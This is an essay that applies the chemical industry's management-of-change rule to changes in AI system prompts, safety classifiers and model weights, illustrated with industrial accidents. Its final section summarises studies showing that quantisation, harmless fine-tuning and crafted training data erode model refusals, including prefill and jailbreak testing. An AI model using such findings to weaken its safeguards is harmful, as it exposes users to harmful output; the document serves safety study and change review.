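# Management of change: applying a chemical-plant safety rule to AI system prompts, safety classifiers and model updates

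## What management of change requires, and which parts of an AI service can be changed

Management of change (MOC) is a safety procedure from the chemical industry. Before a company modifies a hazardous plant, it describes the planned change in writing, reviews how the change could affect safety, gets approval from someone with authority, tells the affected workers and updates the plant's records. Since 1992, US regulations have required this of plants that hold dangerous quantities of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals. The regulations do not apply to companies that run AI chatbots, but those companies also change complicated systems while people are using them, sometimes with bad results. The chemical industry has worked on that problem for much longer.

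### Process safety and the 1992 standard

Management of change is part of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. A short bulletin for plant workers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2008) contrasts process safety with personal safety, which concerns slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Personal accidents usually hurt one person, while a process accident can kill many, including people who live nearby. The bulletin repeats an analogy from Andrew Hopkins, a professor at the Australian National University: airlines try to prevent back injuries among baggage handlers, but no airline thinks this makes its aircraft less likely to crash. A plant's injury rate, which managers have traditionally watched, may therefore be a poor guide to its risk of an explosion.

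The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, drew this distinction in response to disasters. The preamble to its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), gives the history. After the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, OSHA investigated American producers and users of the same chemical and found that its own standards covered daily exposure and small spills but hardly addressed large accidental releases. A release in West Virginia the next year injured 135 people and led OSHA to begin a programme of special inspections. In its report on the programme, OSHA concluded that detailed engineering specifications would not make the industry safe, partly because they tend to "freeze technology", and recommended rules about how companies manage their plants. OSHA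 proposed such a rule in July 1990. Four months later Congress ordered it to issue one and listed fourteen things the rule had to contain, including written procedures for managing change. The rule took effect on 26 May 1992.

The rule is now section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known in the industry as the process safety management (PSM) standard. The current text, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers any process that involves a listed chemical above a threshold quantity, and most processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or easily ignited liquid in one place. It exempts shops, oil and gas drilling, remote sites with no permanent staff, and fuel that a workplace burns only for its own heating or vehicles. The standard has barely changed since it was issued. OSHA has been considering a revision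 since 2013, but the latest event on its *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* page is a public meeting in October 2022. In *Modernize U.S. Process Safety Management Regulations*, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, criticizes the lack of reform. In the Federal Register (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to realign its parallel rule with OSHA's.

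OSHA states in its *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) that the standard relies on documented management controls and sets no specific engineering requirements. The standard's rule on change mentions chemicals but contains no other chemistry, and covers what people must settle before they alter something dangerous. This makes the standard worth considering outside the chemical industry.

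### Paragraph (l), followed through one valve

That rule is paragraph (l), which is fewer than two hundred words long. OSHA called it one of the most important parts of the programme because many of the accidents it had reviewed began with a change to the process. The example of a single valve shows how the rule works.

*Interrelationship of Elements*, an OSHA-funded training sheet, describes a maintenance worker who finds during a routine inspection that a valve no longer meets the applicable code. Nobody makes that type any more, so the plant has to fit a different one. Suppose the old valve is a gate valve, which closes by lowering a plate across the pipe, the new one is a ball valve, which closes by turning a ball with a hole through it, and the pipe carries peroxide. The consultancy ABS Group describes this kind of swap in *Change Control Issue*, an entry in its handbook on the causes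 of incidents. A crew made the swap overnight in an emergency and skipped the review to save time, and the valve later ruptured.

Under paragraph (l)(1), employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect a covered process. The one exemption is replacement in kind, which the standard defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. If the old gate valve had still been on the market, a fitter could have installed a new one without review. Johnson Wax pointed out that OSHA's draft didn't define "replacement in kind", and Exxon supplied the wording, adding that the replacement need not be the same brand and model. Another manufacturer's gate valve would qualify if it met the specification. But an incomplete specification can exempt a change that needs review. If the plant's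 documents specify only a shut-off valve of a certain size and pressure rating, a ball valve also qualifies, and no review considers the peroxide.

Congress had named chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities, but not procedures. A commenter from Air Products and Chemicals objected that this covered only physical changes, and that a new operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as new piping. OSHA replied that it had always meant to include procedures, and added the word to the list. It may be the most useful word in the paragraph for software, where much of what matters is written instruction.

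Paragraph (l)(2) lists five matters that the company must address before any change. Nobody commented on them during the rulemaking, and OSHA kept them almost unchanged in the final rule.

- **The technical basis** is the stated engineering reason why the change should work. For the valve, someone has to show that the new type can take the pressure and temperature, that its materials tolerate peroxide and that it shuts tightly.
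- **The effect on safety and health** is where a reviewer ought to catch the trap. When a ball valve closes, the hole through the ball stays full of liquid. Peroxide decomposes and gives off gas, and in a sealed ball the gas has nowhere to go. A common remedy is a small vent hole drilled in the ball, so that the gas can escape back into the pipe.
- **Changes to operating procedures** follow from the design. A ball valve closes with a quarter turn of a lever, where an operator would have wound a gate valve shut by hand, and closing it too fast can send a pressure shock down the line. A vented ball also works in one direction only, so the fitter needs to know which way round it goes.
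- **The time period** settles whether the ball valve is there for good or only until a suitable gate valve arrives.
- **Authorisation** settles who must approve the change. The paragraph names no job or rank and leaves the choice to the company's own procedure.

Paragraph (l)(3) requires the company to inform and train everyone whose work the change affects before the process, or the affected part of it, starts up again. Some companies wanted to limit this duty to the workers who operate the process. OSHA refused because a maintenance or contract worker who has not heard about a change may cause an accident by doing the job the usual way. In the valve example, a contractor who was not told about the change might refit the valve back to front a year later. OSHA did concede on timing, so training must come before start-up but not necessarily before installation.

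The last two provisions require the company to update its records if a change affects them. These records are the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is the plant's written account of its chemicals, technology and equipment. They matter most to people who were not there when the change happened. In *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), OSHA reported that a programme of refinery inspections had found many refineries with incomplete or out-of-date piping diagrams, the drawings that show how pipes, valves and instruments connect. Such drawings can mislead engineers when they analyse hazards, write repair procedures or install new equipment. OSHA added that bad drawings may be a sign of a bad MOC programme, which seems right, since every unrecorded change makes the drawings less accurate.

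Neither updating provision has a deadline. For larger changes, paragraph (i) of the standard partly fills this gap by requiring a pre-startup safety review whenever a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the company must confirm that the construction matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place, that it has met the requirements of paragraph (l) and that the operators have finished their training. According to the training sheet, adding one valve can involve eleven elements of the standard.

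Paragraph (l) does not set the depth of the review or the qualifications of the reviewer, and it does not require the company to send anything to OSHA. When OSHA totals the paperwork the standard creates, it counts three documents under this paragraph: the written MOC procedure, the updated safety information and the updated operating procedures. The paragraph does not require a form for each change, but a company that wants to prove it considered the five matters will need a written record. A plant could complete every step and still miss the gas in the ball if none of the reviewers knew about peroxide.

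### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is also made of connected parts, and different people can change different parts. Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether it is safe to take two painkillers together.

The question goes first to the surrounding code, the software that assembles the prompt, routes requests and calls the model and the classifiers. The code builds one long text that begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the language model reads before each user's message. The operator is whoever runs the service, either the AI developer itself or a business that rents the developer's model for its own product. A system prompt can be a few lines or many pages long, and it may cover the chatbot's name and tone, the subjects it should avoid and how it should handle medical questions. Users do not normally see it. After the system prompt, the code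 adds the earlier part of the conversation, any documents or search results it has fetched, and finally the question about painkillers.

A safety classifier may check the question before the model answers. This is a separate model, usually much smaller, that scores inputs or outputs for harm and can block them above a set threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, the painkiller question might score 0.3 and pass, while a question about fatal doses might score 0.85 and bring up a crisis line number. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make the chatbot turn away both users, and raising it to 0.9 would make it answer both.

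The assembled text then goes to the language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. The model uses the text to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Another classifier may score the reply as it is generated and cut it off partway.

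A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so what users type in one conversation doesn't change the model they use in the next. Replies can still vary because they are partly random and because the code may fetch different outside material. But when a chatbot starts behaving differently toward all users, by far the most likely explanation is that someone changed one of its parts. The largest such change is a model update, which replaces the deployed model's weights with newly trained ones, whether or not the product's name changes.

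### Who can alter each part, and how fast

The parts differ greatly in how long it takes to alter them, and much less in how many people an alteration reaches.

| Part | Who can alter it | Time an alteration needs | How it reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff, or anyone else with access to the text | Minutes | The code can send the new text with the very next message |
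| Safety classifier | Usually the developer's safety staff | Minutes to move the threshold; days or weeks to retrain the classifier | The new threshold or classifier applies to every message from then on |
| Surrounding code | Software engineers | Hours or days | A software release, often to some of the servers first |
| Model | The developer's training teams | Weeks or months of training and evaluation | The code starts to send requests to the new weights |

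A business that rents a model controls its own system prompt and code, but not the weights. If its software requests the model by a general name instead of a dated version, the weights may change without the business doing anything.

In a chemical plant, physical work delays a change. Someone has to order the ball valve, drain the line and fit the valve, and each step gives a colleague the chance to ask a question. The overnight crew in ABS Group's example had to take the time for review out of an emergency repair. A change to a system prompt has no such delay unless the operator creates one. One person can rewrite a sentence and have it govern millions of conversations within minutes. Model updates are closer to plant engineering, because training takes long enough for testing to run alongside it. Speed also makes a prompt change easier to reverse, since an operator can usually restore yesterday's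 prompt as fast as it published today's, whereas a plant cannot undo an explosion.

The plant's categories fit the chatbot's parts fairly well. A system prompt resembles an operating procedure, so the word that Air Products asked for matters here. A safety classifier resembles an alarm or an automatic shut-off, and its threshold resembles the pressure at which a relief valve opens. The standard also treats any group of interconnected vessels as a single process, because trouble in one can spread to the others. A chatbot's parts can affect one another too. A prompt that suited the old model may affect the new one quite differently, and a classifier trained on the old model's replies may misjudge the new one's.

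Of the rule's requirements, the technical basis fits AI services worst. An engineer can calculate whether a valve will withstand a given pressure, but nobody can calculate from the wording of a new sentence in a system prompt how a language model will respond to it across millions of conversations. Developers have to test it, so the choice of tests is very important.

What would each step of paragraph (l) require of someone who edits a prompt, moves a threshold, releases new code or replaces a model, and would it have prevented the AI failures on record? The second answer depends largely on how each bad change got through. Where someone altered a chatbot without any review, even a crude version of the industrial procedure might have caught the mistake. Where the developer reviewed the change and released it anyway, another approval would have added little, and the procedure could have helped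 only by making the reviewers look at something they had overlooked.

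## How unreviewed modifications cause industrial accidents

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough and killed 28 of the people working there, eighteen years before the American rule on managing change took effect. It began with a temporary pipe that the company had installed two months earlier. A court of inquiry sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. Its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), traces the modification from the first meeting to the explosion.

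### A pipe drawn in chalk

The works belonged to Nypro, which made the raw material for a type of nylon. In one section, air bubbled through cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, in a chain of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran from one to the next. Short, wide pipes joined the reactors, and each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated metal sleeve that absorbs movement as the plant heats and cools. The cyclohexane was at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly one atmosphere), so any large leak would quickly form a cloud of vapour.

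On the evening of 27 March, staff found the fifth reactor leaking through a crack about six feet long. An earlier improvisation had caused the crack. Workers had diluted small cyclohexane leaks with cooling water that contained nitrate. The managers hadn't known that nitrate can crack steel under stress.

Six managers and engineers met the next morning and decided to take out reactor 5, join reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a bypass pipe and start up again. The court could not establish who had suggested the bypass. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked, or whether the other five had cracks too. Nobody at the meeting saw the bypass as more than a "routine plumbing job", and most of the discussion was about getting back into production. The works had no suitably qualified mechanical engineer. Its works engineer had left early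 in the year, Nypro had not yet found a successor, and the colleague coordinating the department had an electrical background.

The openings in the two reactors were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The engineers calculated that this pipe could carry the flow and that, if straight, it would hold the pressure. The only drawing of the bypass was in chalk on the workshop floor. Its two ends were at different heights, so fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between the two remaining bellows.

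The dog-leg mattered because of the way pressure acts on a pipe between two bellows. If the pressure is *P* and the effective cross-section of the bellows is *A*, each end of the assembly receives a push of *PA*, which at Flixborough was about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two pushes are in line and balance each other. If the ends are offset by a height 2*e*, the pushes try to turn the pipe, and each bellows has to resist with a sideways force of

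*F* = *PAe* / *L*

where 2*L* is the distance between the centres of the bellows. The calculation that Nypro's engineers made was for a straight pipe, in which *e* is zero and the sideways force disappears. The bellows were not designed for such a force, and the 38-tonne push also tended to buckle the pipe at its welded corners.

Nobody at Nypro consulted the relevant British Standard or the manufacturer's guide, which explained, with diagrams, that two bellows should not be put out of line in the same pipe without adequate support. The bypass rested on four scaffold poles meant to carry its weight while the fitters worked, and nothing held it down or stopped it from moving sideways. The area engineer had sketched a proper support, but nobody built it and he didn't insist.

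Before the restart, staff filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² and checked it for leaks. The plant's safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11 kg/cm². A test to the British Standard would have exceeded 11 kg/cm², and the court thought it would almost certainly have broken the bypass and averted the disaster. By 4 am on 1 April the plant was running again.

The bypass ran for two months. One witness noticed the pipe seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure, but nobody thought anything was wrong. At the end of May the operators shut the section down to repair a small leak elsewhere, and on 1 June they were heating it up again when the bypass folded and tore away from both reactors, leaving two 28-inch holes. The escaping vapour ignited within about a minute, at 4.53 pm. The explosion was equivalent to 15 to 45 tons of TNT. It injured another 36 people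 on the site and damaged 1,821 houses. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, from which nobody escaped. Far more people would have been at the works on an ordinary working day.

The court concluded that Nypro had introduced into a well-designed plant "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It found no evidence that anyone had knowingly risked lives for the sake of output, but it was sure that the wish to restart had stopped people from seeing that the bypass was an engineering problem. Examining the other reactors first would have kept the plant idle for several days, and the court believed, though not with certainty, that someone would have noticed at least part of the problem in that time.

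### The argument over what broke the bypass

Investigators also found a 50-inch split in a smaller, 8-inch pipe behind the reactors. Consultants for Nypro and for insurers argued that this pipe had failed first. In their account, cyclohexane leaked past loose bolts and caught fire, the flame heated the pipe until it split, and a small explosion outside the pipe knocked down the bypass. They relied partly on eyewitnesses and an amateur film. The court replied that no witness had reliably described both an earlier failure and the collapse of the bypass, and that the condition of the metal was consistent with the pipe splitting in the fire after the main explosion. It also considered the chain of events that the theory required very unlikely.

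The court's explanation also depended on an unlikely event. Experiments showed that the bellows could suddenly deform sideways and that the pipe could then fold up, at pressures the operators might reasonably have reached that afternoon. But calculations gave only a low probability of collapse at those pressures, and the actual pressure is unknown because the explosion destroyed the instrument records. The court accepted this explanation because the alternative required many unlikely events.

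When the House of Commons debated the report in May 1975, one member had already heard of experts criticising its account of the precise cause (Hansard, 1975). The National Archives catalogue still has an entry stating that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the bypass to rupture. This disagreement has little effect on the case for reviewing changes. All the parties accepted that the rupture of the bypass caused the main explosion, and the split in the smaller pipe could not have released nearly enough vapour to cause it. The court also found that the bypass was close to failure even at normal working pressure. If a fire on the 8-inch pipe did cause the rupture, the modification had left the plant unable to withstand a much smaller accident.

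### Anacortes and Baltimore, 1998

A change can be dangerous even if it adds no new equipment. *Management of Change*, a safety bulletin the CSB published in August 2001, describes two American accidents that happened six weeks apart in 1998. In both, the fatal step was an improvised way of clearing out a vessel.

Equilon's oil refinery at Anacortes, Washington, had a unit that converted heavy, tar-like oil into petrol and fuel oil. The process left coke, a coal-like solid, in steel drums several storeys high. When a drum was full, operators cooled it with steam and then water, opened both ends and cut out the coke. On 24 November a storm cut the power, and the refinery stopped producing steam for about twelve hours. One drum had been filling for only an hour and was 7 per cent full. By the time steam returned, oil had begun to set in the pipe leading to the drum, and the operators could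 not get steam in by the usual route.

In a similar accident in 1996, operators put water into a partly filled drum, and when they opened it a torrent of water, oil and coke came out. An internal team recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but the company never completed them. The supervisor in 1998 remembered the accident and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. In the morning he met the operators to decide how to empty it. No engineer was at the meeting. The exposed metal at the bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outer surface showed about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (430°C) for an ordinary full drum. The group concluded that the drum was safe to open if they first injected some steam.

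The crew kept the number of people nearby to a minimum, and the workers who removed the bolts wore breathing apparatus in case the weak flow of steam had left toxic compounds in the tar. When the bottom cover came down, hot vapour poured out and burst into flames, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers. Only the tar next to the wall of the drum had cooled. It insulated the core, where the remaining heat had kept breaking down the oil and had produced a pocket of hot, pressurised liquid and vapour. The drum had stood for about 37 hours, but a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that it needed weeks to cool by standing.

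The accident at Baltimore, Maryland, on 13 October began with a deliberate process change. CONDEA Vista made a detergent ingredient there, using aluminium chloride as the catalyst. About three months before the accident, the plant stopped adding ready-made catalyst and began adding powdered aluminium, which formed the catalyst inside the reactor. The new powder was denser, and at first the plant used too much of it. The reactor's stirrer could not keep the powder moving, so it settled as sludge and blocked the bottom outlet.

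During a maintenance shutdown, operators tried and failed to clear the outlet with high-pressure nitrogen and then with a flow of oil. They took a sample of the sludge to a plant chemist, who found that it reacted with water, giving off heat and an acidic gas, although fresh aluminium powder did not. He still judged water to be a suitable solvent. An engineer estimated how much solid was in the reactor and how much heat it might release, and the two recommended adding water at a ratio of eight to one as fast as possible, so that the surplus would absorb the heat.

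This plan had weaknesses that the laboratory test could not reveal. Gas had escaped freely from the small sample, but the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more sludge. The water also had to go in quickly and without interruption. After it went in, the temperature in the control room rose by 5 to 10°C and levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home.

That evening the shift supervisor telephoned the process supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, and they agreed to try a short burst of steam at the blocked outlet. The shift supervisor wrote one line telling the night shift to clear the plug with steam, and spoke briefly to the night supervisor at handover. The night supervisor did not realise that the steam was meant to be brief. He told an operator to turn it on, and the operator left it running. Within minutes the steam reacted with the sludge and the reactor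 exploded. Nobody was close to it, but four people were hurt, and the damage came to about $13 million.

### Why nobody saw the danger

In each accident, people relied on equipment or procedures that suited an earlier state of the plant. The clearest example is Flixborough, where at least one technician used to let the pressure climb to about 9.2 kg/cm² during start-ups before releasing some of it. The court saw no danger in this practice while the plant was as designed, because the safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm², before anything broke. After the bypass was installed at the end of March, the weakest part of the plant could burst at a pressure below the valves' setting. Nobody knew this, so nobody lowered the setting or warned the operators. On 1 June the plant was also short of nitrogen, and the operators would lose some if they released too much pressure. The Department of Employment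 report cleared them of all blame.

At Baltimore, the stirrer was inadequate for the new catalyst, and at Anacortes the staff had no written procedure for a nearly empty drum. A chatbot's safety tests similarly go out of date if someone later rewrites the system prompt.

The new dangers were also harder to see than the problems that the changes solved. Anyone could see a cracked reactor or a blocked outlet, but not a sideways force on a bellows or the heat in the middle of a mass of tar. The measurements people took were misleading. The sensors at Anacortes were on the outside of the drum. At Baltimore, the temperature sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so the steady reading that satisfied the chemist and the engineer was not the temperature of the sludge. The bypass at Nypro passed a leak test, but the staff never tested its strength. It then ran for two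 months without trouble, which showed only that conditions had not yet been severe enough to make it fail.

Missing expertise explains much of this, but not all. Nypro's senior managers were chemical engineers who failed to recognise a fairly simple mechanical engineering problem. At Anacortes, experienced operators had nobody with them who was likely to do the heat calculation. Baltimore is a harder case for supporters of formal review, because a chemist and an engineer studied the problem, with an experiment and some arithmetic, and still recommended something dangerous. The CSB thought a hazard analysis could have helped, but wrote only that a technical manager "may have detected" the flaws. A proper written instruction might have done more by telling the night shift how long to apply the steam, although even a short burst into that sludge may not have been safe.

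None of these decisions had to be made immediately. After the works engineer left, Nypro told its engineers they could take problems to J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer with a related company. Hughes told the court that, if asked, he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before a restart, but nobody asked him. The CSB concluded that neither of the 1998 accidents involved an emergency that called for a rapid decision.

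Its main recommendation was that companies apply management of change to abnormal situations and departures from procedure, as well as to planned modifications. At Anacortes nobody had fitted a new part to the drum, so a company that looked only for altered equipment would not have started a review. The CSB advised companies to set safe limits for each process and train workers to recognise when they are outside them. Without that training the rest of the advice has little effect, because workers won't call for a review of a change they haven't noticed. For the review itself, the CSB recommended involving people with different expertise, using a hazard analysis suited to the risk, requiring approval at a level that matches the danger, and writing instructions that include the hazards and safe limits.

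The CSB quoted 1989 guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, which recommends handling departures from normal procedure as variances that are approved, documented and time-limited. A variance request should explain what the staff plan to do differently, why, for how long and with what precautions. At Anacortes, writing down the reason for believing that the drum was cool might have led someone to question it. Variances can go wrong too, as one did before the 2015 explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California.

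### How many accidents begin with a change

Three accidents cannot show how common this is, especially as the CSB chose two of them to make a point about change. In *Out of control* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving failures of control systems, the electronics and software that run machinery. This focus makes the booklet more relevant to AI services than most accident statistics. According to *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, an article on FMLink, a site for facilities managers, HSE traced 20 per cent of the incidents primarily to changes after commissioning, when the system was already in service. It traced 44 per cent to poor specification, 15 per cent to design and implementation, 15 per cent to operation and maintenance, and 6 per cent to installation and commissioning.

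The 20 per cent figure represents seven of 34 incidents. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 10 and 37 per cent. This sample was not random, because HSE was using case studies to raise awareness of failures that simple precautions would have prevented. The analysis also dates from the first edition of 1995, although HSE considers that its lessons still apply. If the figures are roughly right, uncontrolled changes are a substantial cause of failure, but more than twice as many failures begin with a bad specification, which a later review of changes might not catch.

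*The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) classified 630 chemical accidents between 1990 and 2015 from databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. Of the 1,633 causes it identified, 149 (9.1 per cent) were failures to manage a change. These ranked sixth, behind failures in hazard analysis, operating procedures, employee participation, training and equipment maintenance. Most accidents had several causes, however, so the share of accidents involving a failure to manage change could be larger. If the study counted such failures no more than once per accident, they played a part in 149 of the 630 accidents, or nearly a quarter.

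Of those 149 cases, 68 were requested modifications, such as an alteration to raise output, and 46 were responses to breakdowns. Only 15 were temporary changes, the category in which Piong and colleagues place Flixborough. They blame the breakdown cases mainly on lack of time and pressure to restart, much as the court of inquiry did for Flixborough in 1975. They also repeat another paper's claim that 80 per cent of large incidents trace back to failures in managing change, a far higher share than their own data show.

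Other counts vary widely. The conference paper *Analysis of key contributors to process safety incidents* (2022) attributes 14 per cent to management of change, which put it fourth. In *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) studied 79 accidents at American chemical manufacturers. Change was not among the three most common factors, which were design, preventive maintenance, and safeguards and controls. The sample included only accidents with a finished investigation, some of them by the companies themselves, and an industry association sponsored the study.

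The lowest figure comes from *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018). Laughland, a safety consultant, searched the European Union's official database of major accidents and found that only four of 891 reports explicitly concerned the management of change. Laughland found this hard to believe and judged the information in the database very poor. The gap between four in 891 and nearly a quarter probably has more to do with how people write and classify accident reports than with the accidents themselves. A reviewer could plausibly file Flixborough, for example, under design, hazard analysis, training or change.

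These collections leave out modifications that did no harm, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely an unreviewed change is to end in an accident. They also mix different failures together. Wang and colleagues use the same label for companies that had no procedure for managing change, companies that had one and didn't use it, and companies whose review was inadequate, as at Geismar, Louisiana, before an explosion in 2013. In the four European reports that Laughland found, the companies had not used any procedure. When OSHA inspected American refineries between 2007 and 2011, 39 of its 92 citations on management of change were for failing to establish or implement a procedure, and the other 53 were for breaking other parts of the rule.

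## What counts as a change

A company can review a change only if someone recognises it as one. The sole exemption in paragraph (l) is replacement in kind. The eCFR text of Appendix C to the standard, a set of non-binding OSHA guidelines, describes a change as any modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials or processing conditions other than a replacement in kind.

### How OSHA draws the line

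A company judges a new part against the design specification, as with the gate valve. It judges day-to-day operation against the operating limits, the approved ranges for pressure, temperature, flow and so on. Suppose the approved range for a reactor is 150 to 160°C. An operator can go from 152 to 158 without asking anybody, but going to 165 is a change, even though nobody has touched the equipment. OSHA's reason for the ranges is that operators need some flexibility to do their jobs.

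Appendix C also gives examples of changes. Changes in technology can come from new raw materials, a different catalyst (as at Baltimore), a higher production rate, an experiment or unavailable equipment. Changes in equipment include new construction materials, "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks, which are devices that automatically stop a process or block an unsafe action. A company therefore needs to review a rewrite of the software controlling a reactor, just as it would review new piping.

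OSHA suggests that an authorised person review a minor, well-understood change using a checklist and that the company tell the people affected. For a complex or significant change, it suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

*Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators, says that mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts require a review if they affect the chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities of a covered process. If a plant cuts the number of operators, the remaining ones may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the company has to review the cut and perhaps rewrite the procedures for a smaller crew. A large cut to the maintenance budget may make inspections less frequent, which is also a change to a procedure. Replacing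 corporate staff who have nothing to do with operations or maintenance needs no review.

Fairfax, who was OSHA's director of enforcement programs, wrote that the memorandum added no new type of change to the rule. But it covers organizational changes, which engineers could easily miss. At Flixborough, the works engineer's departure left nobody on site qualified to judge the bypass, and by Fairfax's reasoning the vacancy itself would have required a review. The same would apply if an AI company halved the team that reads reports of bad replies, or cut the time allowed for testing.

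### A part without a full specification

Much of this carries over easily to AI services. Software is already on OSHA's list, a safety classifier is a kind of interlock, and anyone can compare two versions of a system prompt letter by letter. The model is harder to deal with because its specification is incomplete. A developer can specify its size, structure, training data and, in general terms, how it should behave. But training produces the weights, and no document lists the reply the model should give to every possible message, so nobody can check new weights against a specification the way a fitter checks a valve.

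On a strict reading, only an exact copy of the weights, such as the same file loaded onto another server, would count as a replacement in kind. A looser reading would exempt any version that does as well as the old one on general quality tests. People often use such tests to approve compressed models, and several recent experiments show that this can go badly wrong.

### Compressed copies

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, which makes the model about a quarter of its original size, so it can run on a laptop or a phone. Nobody retrains the model, and the copy seems nearly as capable as the original. Of all the things people do to a model, this looks most like a replacement in kind.

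Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, a standard quality score improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original's, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5, so a test of quality alone would have rated the copy better than the original.

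Seven of the nine cases came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In GGUF, the other family of formats, copies with about five or more bits per weight changed refusal by less than 3 points. An AI judge scored the replies, and all nine cases held up when a second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 of them. The models were small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

A compressed model can also become more cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, Kaya started the reply to each of 562 harmful requests with the first few words of a compliant answer, taken from a copy of the same model stripped of its refusals, and let the model continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 18.0 per cent of the time, and its 4-bit copy 24.2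 per cent. Another test used 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get round a model's safeguards. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of them, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at judging harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

Kaya found that the size of an alteration does not predict the size of its effect, so a company cannot exempt alterations just because they are small. One format reduced general performance more than any other in all three models, yet left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the first test almost unchanged. Random alterations as large as the rounding errors had an average effect close to zero, but when Kaya scaled the real rounding errors up or down, behaviour moved roughly in proportion. The particular pattern of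 errors mattered, and nobody can tell what it is from the compression settings. Kaya concluded that each copy has to be compared with its original.

The same experiments show why a company couldn't require identical replies. An 8-bit copy is far more precise than a 4-bit one, and none of the 8-bit copies showed a significant shift in the rate of harmful replies. But in the first test, only 8 per cent of the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies matched the original's word for word. A usable specification would have to set a rate, such as the share of harmful requests refused, and a tolerance around it. Kaya treated two versions as equivalent if their rates differed by no more than five points, allowing for statistical uncertainty. That tolerance could be far too wide for a service that handles millions of conversations.

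### Harmless training data

Businesses often adapt a model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. These may be harmless, such as customer-service replies or exam questions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which training on grade-school maths problems weakened the safeguards of a Llama 2 chat model.

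Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models that had complied with almost none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model complied with 85.7 per cent. Its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell by only about 10 per cent, so a company that tested only the model's knowledge would have seen a modest loss and missed the much larger loss of safety. Randomly selected examples did about as much damage as those chosen because they worked most strongly against the safety training.

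Guo and colleagues think that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. In support, they found that starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful compliance by 50 per cent without further training.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data had a comparatively modest effect on three small models, so the 85.7 per cent is probably not typical. But the researchers did serious damage with harmless questions that they had altered so that the model tended to refuse them, paired with the ordinary helpful answers. In one experiment they put the same four alarming keywords into each question. When the keywords always came at the end, the fine-tuned model complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests. When they were scattered through the question,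 it complied with 69 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, but the gap is large. Both sets of training data contained the same words and the same harmless answers, so someone reading them could not have told which would do the harm.

### Reworded prompts

Rewording a system prompt does not change the model's weights, and its effects seem more regular than those of a weight update. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same user requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification.

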